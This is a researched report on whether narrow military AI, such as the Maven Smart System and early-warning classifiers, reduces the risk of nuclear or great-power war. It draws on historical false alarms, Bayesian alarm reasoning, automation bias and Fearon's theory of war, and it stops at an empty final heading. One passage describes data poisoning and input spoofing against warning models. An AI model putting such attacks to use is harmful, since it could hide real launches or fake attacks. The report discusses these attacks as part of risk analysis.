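# Whether narrow military AI lowers the risk of catastrophic war through better intelligence and precision

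## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Narrow military AI is software trained for one military task, such as recognising vehicles in satellite images. It differs from general-purpose models, like the language models behind ChatGPT, and from AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Armed forces use narrow AI mainly to sort intelligence and find targets. Some officials and analysts think it could also make the worst wars less likely. Software that exposes a false report of a missile attack, or shows a government what its rival's forces are doing, might prevent a war that neither side wants. Supporters make the same argument for software that checks compliance with arms control treaties, keeps bombs from hitting civilians, or shoots down drones and missiles.

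Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that AI could speed up early warning and so give leaders more time to calm a nuclear crisis. Early warning means the sensors, analysis and procedures that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. Pentagon officials talk mostly about AI in conventional war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presents AI as a way to make better decisions faster.

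### Two claims that can come apart

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a single-task program cannot have goals of its own, so it cannot turn on its operators or start a war for its own ends. The second is that bad information and poor aim cause many wars and needless deaths, so better information and accuracy will make both rarer.

The control claim is fairly solid. An image classifier takes in pixels and returns labels. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, fears AI agents because they take initiative, act without direct human oversight and learn over time, and a classifier with fixed settings does none of these things. But programs without goals can still do harm. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, describe a model that gives too much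 weight to routine movements of a rival's nuclear forces. Its output goes to a second model, which summarizes the signs of an attack for national leaders and so gives them a false picture.

The control claim could therefore be true even if the causal claim is false. Suppose an obedient, accurate tool finds all of a rival's missile launchers. The rival may fire first for fear of losing them, and would not be reassured by the tool's lack of goals. Most of the serious disagreement is about the causal claim.

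### What counts as narrow

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the word "narrow" both to programs that follow if-then rules written by people and to programs that learn patterns from data to categorise information. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, draws the line between algorithms designed to complete a specific task and AI that could follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms for new problems.

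Three examples cover most of the ground:

- An image classifier searches satellite pictures or drone video for objects it has learned to recognise, and marks them for an analyst to check.
- A sensor-fusion tool combines reports from radar, cameras and intercepted signals into one picture of an area.
- An interceptor's guidance software estimates where an incoming drone or missile is heading and steers a defensive missile to meet it.

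McDonnell and colleagues call the AI of their time "narrow and brittle", meaning that it can fail badly outside the conditions it was trained on. They imagine a missile whose guidance software has learned an enemy's peacetime defences and the wartime defences that planners expected. If the enemy defends itself differently, the software may not detect the difference, let alone adapt to it.

### What the Maven Smart System is made of

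Much of the evidence about military AI comes from the Maven Smart System, the main US software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several quite different parts of Maven, though it is often treated as a single AI system.

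| Part of Maven | What it does | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | Find and label possible targets in satellite and drone video | Narrow AI |
| Data fusion | Puts many feeds (179 in one US command in 2024) on a single map | Narrow, and largely data integration |
| Strike recommendations | Propose and rank the aircraft or weapons available for a strike | Narrow |
| Language-model tools | Answer questions, read documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, help develop courses of action | General-purpose AI |

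The language models contribute substantially to Maven. One unnamed official at the US agency that produced Maven's vision models estimated to the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it a further five times faster. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the same agency, told her that language models can also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, which takes far more judgement than labelling a truck.

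Evidence from before November 2024 mostly reflects narrow AI. That month, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto classified networks, where CSIS describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to work. The earlier evidence includes a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. It also includes early strikes in Somalia, where *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. The Iran war of 2026 is a mixed case because Maven included Claude by then.

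The language models in Maven have changed since. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models months earlier. Its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Even so, a finding about Maven from spring 2026 concerns a different mix of models from the one in use by autumn.

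In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Project Maven is not a nuclear command system, but he worries that its vision models, or language models that staff use for planning, can influence the assessments that eventually reach the people who decide on nuclear use. Those people may not know that AI had any part in the assessments.

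### Three routes to an unwanted large war

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of nuclear war, or of a war between great powers that kills millions. Few military tools could cause harm on that scale by themselves. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) concentrates on two ways AI might do so, through swarms of autonomous weapons and through its links to nuclear weapons. McDonnell and colleagues assume that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a major conventional war. If they are right, AI with no connection to nuclear weapons can still affect the risk of nuclear war by changing how often such conventional wars begin or how far they spread.

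An unwanted war could start if sensors or software falsely report an attack and a leader retaliates. The Soviet warning system produced such a report in 1983, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be an error. The most obvious use of better detection is to prevent false warnings like this one.

Leaders can also misread a real event. When a headquarters loses contact with several of its warning sensors, the cause may be a technical fault or the start of an attack. During a conventional war, a government may wrongly conclude that its opponent is targeting its nuclear command system. Analysts call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows because one side's acts are misread or have unintended effects. More data helps only if it bears on the opponent's purpose, and a picture of a moving launcher doesn't show why it is moving.

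The remaining route is fear of losing one's forces. A government that expects its nuclear weapons to be destroyed may use them while it still can. Here the rival's accurate information creates the danger. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a report that came out of workshops held by the research organisation RAND in 2017: even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". Better intelligence can therefore frighten the side being watched, while the causal claim depends on knowledge calming people.

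Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz notes that war remains possible under these conditions, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Stability rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state with that ability can safely wait when a warning looks doubtful, because waiting will not disarm it. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide much of this assurance because they are hard to find. Tools that find them make counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, look more feasible.

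### Errors, and trust in the machine

A detector can raise a false alarm, which reports an attack, target or violation that is not there, or make a missed detection, which fails to report one that is. Making a given detector more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Better software can reduce both errors, but someone still has to choose how sensitive the detector should be. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how common the attack, target or violation is to begin with. Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms, even from a very good system, will be false.

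Most military AI today is decision-support software, which sorts intelligence and proposes assessments, targets or actions to a human who decides. Its value depends on how much that human trusts it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events when it did not prompt them, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The experiment tested monitoring rather than war, but it shows that adding a good tool can make the overall result worse.

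People can also show algorithm aversion, which means trusting a machine's output less than its accuracy warrants. Hruby and Miller call this a "trust gap". An officer with automation bias might pass on a false alarm, while one with algorithm aversion might ignore software that correctly identifies the alarm as false. Horowitz expects trust to swing from too much to too little before it settles near the right level.

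### Four questions for any claimed benefit

A benefit has to survive four questions before it counts as a reduction in catastrophic risk.

1. Does the tool work? Good results on peacetime data are weak evidence here. Crises and wars are rare and differ from one another, so a model may have had little chance to learn the conditions in which leaders would most need it.
2. Do people use it as claimed? Messmer hopes that faster analysis will give leaders longer to think. Commanders could equally spend the saved minutes on acting sooner. McDonnell and colleagues warn that if the United States, Russia and China all chase that advantage, each could end up with less time.
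3. How do opponents respond? A state that falls behind in AI might loosen its control over nuclear weapons so that local commanders can fire if attacked, which would raise the risk of accidental use. McDonnell and colleagues allow that the danger, if everyone understood it, might also make all sides more cautious. Outsiders find it hard to judge how good military software is, so a state may react to an ability its rival does not have.
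4. Does the gain reach catastrophic scale? A more accurate strike may save a family and leave the odds of nuclear war exactly where they were. To count, a gain has to make one of the three routes less likely, or make a major conventional war rarer or easier to contain.

### Who holds which view

Messmer is hopeful, provided that governments first understand the risks better and that AI is kept out of launch decisions altogether. The Pentagon is optimistic with fewer reservations, but mostly about speed and effectiveness in conventional operations, which is little evidence about the chance of nuclear war.

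Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, accepts that AI could improve early warning, treaty monitoring and the safety of warheads, but thinks faster nuclear decisions with less human involvement would probably do more harm than those gains would do good. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers integrating AI into nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval, the usual safeguard, may not guarantee control.

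A third group does not give one answer for every use. Hruby and Miller find AI in nuclear weapon systems "neither all good or all bad". They consider decision-support tools relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilising, but reject automated retaliation as far too dangerous. McDonnell and colleagues are less sure about decision support, and think that it, like missile defence, could raise or lower nuclear risk. Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides but no empirical evidence to settle the matter, because the integration of AI into nuclear systems is at too early a stage.

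## Detecting a missile attack and ruling out false alarms

Narrow AI could affect the risk of nuclear war most directly through early warning, because a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The idea can also be checked against past false alarms. Declassified documents show in some detail what went wrong in the American ones of 1979 and 1980, and researchers have worked out a likely cause for the Soviet one of 1983.

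### How a warning reaches a leader

In the US warning system, satellites first detect the infrared glow of a burning missile motor, and ground radars should pick up the missile itself minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, calls the use of both kinds of sensor a critical design feature because they respond to different physical effects. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a hot motor to a satellite, but a radar will not track it as a missile.

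In 1980 the data went to four command posts: NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for air and missile attack; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon; and a backup site in Maryland. When something looked suspicious, duty officers discussed it in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces began taking steps to survive an attack. The president would join only at the last level, the "missile attack conference", which nobody had ever called as of October 1980.

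At the lowest level, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, almost seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Various sources in the atmosphere and on the ground produce heat signals like a missile's.

In 2021, Hruby and Miller described much the same chain. A satellite detection triggers an alert at NORAD, and analysts check it against radar and work out where the missile is heading. The warning goes to military and political leaders only if the analysts believe it. In Russia, by their account, an automated warning goes to the leadership at once, while a duty officer reports on a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake.

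In Soviet times, several steps separated an alarm from a launch. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call among the top leaders, who could then send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear suitcases. That command only opened the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders could order retaliation. Russia's published doctrine now allows a nuclear response to warning data alone, though Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

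Machine learning could enter this chain at several points, most of which Hruby and Miller discuss.

| Stage | The job | What machine learning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and radar sites | Pick out possible launches from other signals | Compare a heat signal with earlier launches from the same place, and filter out natural sources |
| Data fusion | Check satellite reports against radar | Combine both with other intelligence into one estimate of how likely an attack is |
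| Attack characterisation | Calculate paths and likely targets | Predict the paths of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre and which ground radars detect late |
| Equipment monitoring | Find faulty sensors, computers and links | Recognise patterns of errors that point to a fault |

Some of this work had begun by 2021. Hruby and Miller cite a report that NORAD was working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, to build Pathfinder, a system that combines data from military, commercial and government sensors.

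### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the false alarm was convincing because it matched the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles and did not look like a local glitch.

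*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos prepared for President Jimmy Carter, reports that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, which indicated that the alarm was false. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the airborne command post meant for the president had left without him.

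Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter in one of those memos that nobody had raised their alert level. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown was closer to the events, but he had a reason to be reassuring. NORAD never established exactly what had gone wrong. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of work that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

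A faulty chip caused the next alarms. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. It cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

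The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, lists three incidents. On 28 May a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Early on 3 June it showed 2, then 200, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, and the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began. The false alarm recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. A software change meant to recognise a repeat did not do so immediately.

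NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because their data came by another route, and its staff could not see what NORAD was sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts still concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were getting different numbers.

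Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. about a Soviet attack, then a second reporting 2,200 missiles. He was a minute from phoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and a run of stray 2s would explain the figure of 2,200.

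### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct it from the position of Cosmos 1382, the satellite on duty. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a very shallow angle, which normally helped the atmosphere absorb stray sunlight. That night the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensor. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported one launch and then more, up to a total of five.

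Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which had joined the warning system only that year, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radar could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. Petrov's main argument depended on an assumption about American strategy and would have misled him in a small attack. His judgement was right, but he had weaker evidence for it than American officers had in 1979.

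According to Podvig, an alarm like the one Petrov faced could have started the decision process that leads to retaliation, but that process had several more steps. His view is more cautious than the usual account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war.

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Black Brant research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear suitcase was active for the first time in a real alert, before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

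Machine learning might not have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995, because the sensors worked correctly each time. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in the computer systems behind the sensors, and NORAD fixed them with ordinary engineering. It added error-checking code, a screen that showed outgoing messages, a test message that no longer looked like an attack, and a separate site for testing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in 1981 that such changes should prevent a repeat. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, but the crews had not received the written notice of its launch.

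The 1983 Soviet false alarm is the best case for machine learning. A classifier trained on sunlit clouds at that angle might well have rejected the signal, but the satellites were so new that there can hardly have been any examples to train it on. The Soviet Union later modified its software to filter out such events. It also apparently assigned another satellite to watch the missile fields from a very different angle, so that a reflection could not affect both at once.

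### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a second view is worth so much. The chance that an alarm is real is

*P*(attack given alarm) = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm when there is none. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose an attack comes in 1 of every 10 million hours, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. Over 10 million hours, which is about 1,140 years, there will be one attack and about 1,000 false alarms. Any single alarm therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

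| Situation (illustrative) | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm in normal times | 0.1% |
| Two alarms, from fully independent sensors | 91% |
| Two alarms, where the second sensor repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats half of them | 0.2% |
| One alarm in a crisis, with an attack in 1 of every 1,000 hours | 91% |

A second, independent sensor would repeat a given false alarm only once in 10,000 times, so when both sensors report an attack, there is a 91% chance that it is real. If the second sensor repeats even 1% of the first one's false alarms, that chance falls to 9%, and if it repeats half of them, it adds almost nothing. The false-alarm rate in this example is not unreasonably high compared with real systems. In 1979 and 1980, three false reports led to threat assessment conferences, or roughly one every 5,000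 hours.

Satellites and radars can check each other because they fail for different reasons. If one AI model processes both feeds, or if two models learned from the same simulated attacks, a software flaw can affect both at once. The same error would then look to leaders like two independent confirmations. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the false attacks partly because some sensor data reached them directly, without passing through NORAD's computers. An AI tool that combined the sensor data and replaced those direct feeds would remove that check. If it ran alongside them, it could still help, for instance by tracking how often each sensor has been wrong and under what conditions.

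Training can also give a classifier the wrong base rate. Developers often use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because the training data would otherwise contain too few of the rare kind. Unless somebody corrects for this, the software's estimates assume that attacks are as common as quiet hours. With the figures above, it would give a single alarm a 99.99% probability of being real, when the true probability is 0.1%.

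The crisis row is the most worrying. The sensor is no worse than before, but the same alarm is now persuasive because war has become more likely. Fear can have this effect even if the opponent does not intend to attack, because leaders judge the alarm using their own estimate of the base rate. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Precautions add to the danger. After the June alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with their own, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not assure them that this would not happen.

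### Learning from attacks that never happened

There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz concludes that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw.

The shortage of training data is uneven. States have tested ballistic missiles for decades, so real heat signatures exist for many types, and Hruby and Miller suggest filling gaps for newer missiles with physical models of how their motors burn. Examples of false signals are also plentiful. Each of the thousands of events that American duty officers reviewed in 1979 and 1980 is a potential training example, and by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena that can confuse satellites. Data are much scarcer for hypersonic missiles and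 for failures of the warning system itself. This suggests that machine learning would be good at filtering out routine false signals but least dependable when something new happens, as was the case with most of the alarms that reached senior officers in these years.

Opponents can also deceive the software. Hruby and Miller distinguish two methods. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training examples, and the effect may go unnoticed until the system makes a mistake. In spoofing, the attacker leaves the model alone and feeds it a signal designed to be misread, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Either method might hide a real launch. A third party could also fake an attack as a diversion, setting two states against each other even if both were trying to avoid war.

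An enemy able to produce false alarms at will could wear down a crew's trust in the warnings before attacking, even if nobody believed the false alarms. In June 1980 Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of false warnings.

Horowitz doubts that many armed forces would hand early warning entirely to a machine, because they test important systems strictly, want them to work, and dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. Senior officers have sometimes been keener on automation. Hruby and Miller cite February 2020 testimony in which General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, favoured having people supervise missile detection, rather than make each final decision, to gain the speed of machines.

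### How people treat a machine's advice

If people keep the final say, the result depends on whether they can tell when the software is wrong. In the known false alarms from 1979 to 1983, crews recognized the error. But they were used to crude equipment that failed often, and crews with better software might be less ready to doubt it.

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them. They knew that only the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among those working without it. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time.

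The participants were not professional crews, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. Still, the set-up resembles a warning post in the way that matters, because good evidence was available on another display. The participants stopped looking at that display. The officers of 1979 and 1980 avoided disaster by checking the other evidence they had.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested trust on a larger scale, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had gone through much more testing than others were told. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who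 knew the most.

That pattern suggests training could help, because warning officers can learn much more about their software than the public knows. Leaders are a greater concern, since they may know just enough about AI to be impressed by it. However, the experiment surveyed members of the public, so it provides little evidence of how anyone would behave with only a few minutes to decide.

Horowitz's forecast that trust will swing from too much to too little before it settles rests on a three-stage model, which draws on research of this kind. In the first stage, people expect more from a new technology than it can deliver, and Horowitz considers this stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. His military example is from 2003, when misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defence system's identification of aircraft led to deaths by friendly fire. Disappointment then leads to a trust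 gap, in which people trust the technology too little even though it keeps improving. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. In the third stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

He does not claim that every technology passes through these stages in order. An accident can set adoption back, and a little distrust of missile warnings may be healthy. A harder problem is that calibration needs feedback. Warning crews get plenty of feedback about false alarms, because no missiles arrive, but none about how the software would perform in a real attack. Even after decades of experience, they might therefore not know when to believe an alarm, though they have learned when to dismiss one.

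### What nuclear states do and what they have promised

Little is publicly known about AI in working warning systems. Shanahan saw no plans to put AI directly into nuclear command, but quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, with humans keeping authority over them. Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that Russia planned to add AI to its national defence control centre in Moscow, and saw early signs that China was interested in using AI for warning. Chinese researchers worry about missing an attack, which could encourage China to build a sensitive system that gives more false alarms.

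Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most tempted to rely on AI, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. The states that rely on AI the most would then be those with the least time, the thinnest sensor networks, and the fewest independent sources to check it against.

Several nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In a 2022 paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted just over half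 of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some explicit statement of this kind.

The Biden-Xi statement deals with the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could honour it and still act on a false warning from software. The phrase about "informing" decisions in the 2022 paper is broader and arguably covers early warning. According to Shanahan, similar language appeared in the first draft of a 2023 US declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Horowitz says sixty countries have endorsed the declaration. The Biden-Xi agreement is not binding, and Shanahan leaves open whether later administrations will follow through.

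Rivals could also guard against false alarms by comparing what their sensors detect. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning data. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that the date change would make computers fail, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together at a temporary centre in Colorado. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The two governments argued over taxes on American equipment and over who would be liable for damage, and then relations worsened, partly because of US missile defence plans.

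A centre like this would do little to expose a deliberate attack, since the attacker could withhold or fake its data. It would be far more useful in a false alarm like the one in 1995, when an American officer in the same room could have told the Russians that the rocket came from a Norwegian research range.

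## Judging an opponent's intentions and having time to decide

A warning crew has minutes to work out whether missiles are on their way. Most wars can be detected earlier, because an army has to move troops, fuel and ammunition for weeks before it can attack. Supporters of narrow AI hope that software that tracks these preparations will keep governments from misjudging each other and give leaders more time to think.

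### How software watches an army

Judging an opponent's intentions starts with counting its equipment. A vision model can count the vehicles at a barracks, the wagons in a railway yard or the aircraft at an airfield each time a satellite passes over. Other programs sort intercepted radio and radar signals by type and location, which can show that a headquarters has moved even if nobody can read its messages. Supplies can be better evidence of intent than tanks, since an army on exercise has little need for large stocks of blood.

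The software uses months of such counts to establish what is normal at each site, then flags departures from it. If a depot usually holds between 30 and 50 trucks, the software sends a count of 70 to an analyst. SIPRI calls systems that organise data in this way descriptive. Predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive ones recommend a response.

Armed forces can now track and strike targets on a very large scale. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces tracked hundreds of thousands of moving parts in the 2026 Iran war, and that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But those countries were already at war, so nobody had to guess whether Iran was hostile.

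The main difficulty in peacetime is deciding what an unusual pattern means. A program that checks 1,000 sites a day and wrongly flags each one once in 1,000 days will produce an average of one false flag a day. Analysts can ignore a single flag and wait for several together, but a large military exercise also sets off many at once. Even though each of those flags correctly marks a change in routine, analysts may wrongly conclude that the army is preparing to attack.

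### Why ignorance might cause war

The best-known argument that information matters comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995). War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why they fail to find it.

He imagines two states dividing $100, where fighting would cost each of them $20. If a state is certain it would win, it values war at $80 and will accept nothing less. The table extends his example to other beliefs.

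| What the two states believe | Least that each will accept | Splits that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the odds are even | $30 | Anything from 30/70 to 70/30 |
| Each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning | $40 | Anything from 40/60 to 60/40 |
| Each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning | $55 | None |
| Both know that whoever attacks first has a 75% chance | $55 | None |

Overconfidence on both sides can rule out a peaceful deal. Rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds of winning, so in Fearon's account any disagreement must come from private information, such as secret plans or the real quality of an army. They could share what they know and settle, but each also has reasons to mislead the other. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise.

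In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they had expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended.

Sensors can help a state judge an opponent's intentions without relying on its word. Fearon argues that a threat is convincing only if a bluffing state would hesitate to make it, and moving an army is more convincing than a speech because it is expensive. Software that spots such movements quickly could make real threats easier to recognise. But mobilising troops also makes it harder for leaders to back down in front of their own public, so a clearer signal can come with a higher risk of war.

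As Singer points out, a government cannot count a rival's software as it counts ships and tanks, so AI also creates new secrets. Two states might see each other's forces better than ever and still disagree about who would win a war.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) doubts that private information can explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. He considers Fearon's conditions necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, better information could still make war less likely, but a single peaceful outcome would be weak evidence that it had.

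### What accurate sensors leave out

A count of tanks shows what an army could do, but it is much weaker evidence of what the government has decided, and the government may not have decided yet. SIPRI draws on a distinction between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as an opponent's intentions or resolve. Software may predict very well where a missile will land, because physics governs its path, but do badly at inferring a leader's thoughts from a troop movement.

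The security dilemma makes an opponent's intentions harder to judge. When one state arms to protect itself, it can make its neighbour less safe, and the neighbour may arm in turn. Both may want only to defend themselves, but weapons meant for defence often look the same as weapons meant for attack. Fearon argues that the dilemma alone does not explain war, because it does not explain why the two governments could not clear up the misunderstanding. Satellite pictures will not clear it up if it is about motives.

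It also matters who has the information. Before the war of 1904, Japan's intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had about an even chance of winning if they attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win themselves. The Russians refused to make real concessions because they did not think Japan would dare to fight. According to Fearon, most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not prove its strength without revealing its plan of attack. Japan's excellent intelligence left the dangerous disagreement about its chances in place, and helped it plan its attack.

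A state with superior AI would face the same choice. It could show a rival what its software has found, which would teach the rival what to hide, or it could keep quiet and let the rival go on misjudging the military balance.

Even perfect shared knowledge would not prevent every war. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They understand each other completely, and neither can trust a promise. He calls this a commitment problem. For states, no peaceful division is stable when

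*F* − *S* > *a* + *b*

where *F* is one state's chance of winning if it attacks first, *S* is its chance if it waits and the other attacks, and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of what they are fighting over. In the last row of the table, *F* is 0.75, *S* is 0.25 and the costs add up to 0.4, so each side does better by attacking. The minimum demands are the same as for two overconfident states, but more information cannot lower them.

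AI could make this problem worse by increasing the advantage of striking first, or by convincing leaders that it does. Singer says many people believe AI favours the attacker in every kind of conventional war. He compares this to the belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which helped rush Europe into war and proved wrong once the armies were stuck in trenches.

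### The Soviet attempt to compute the danger

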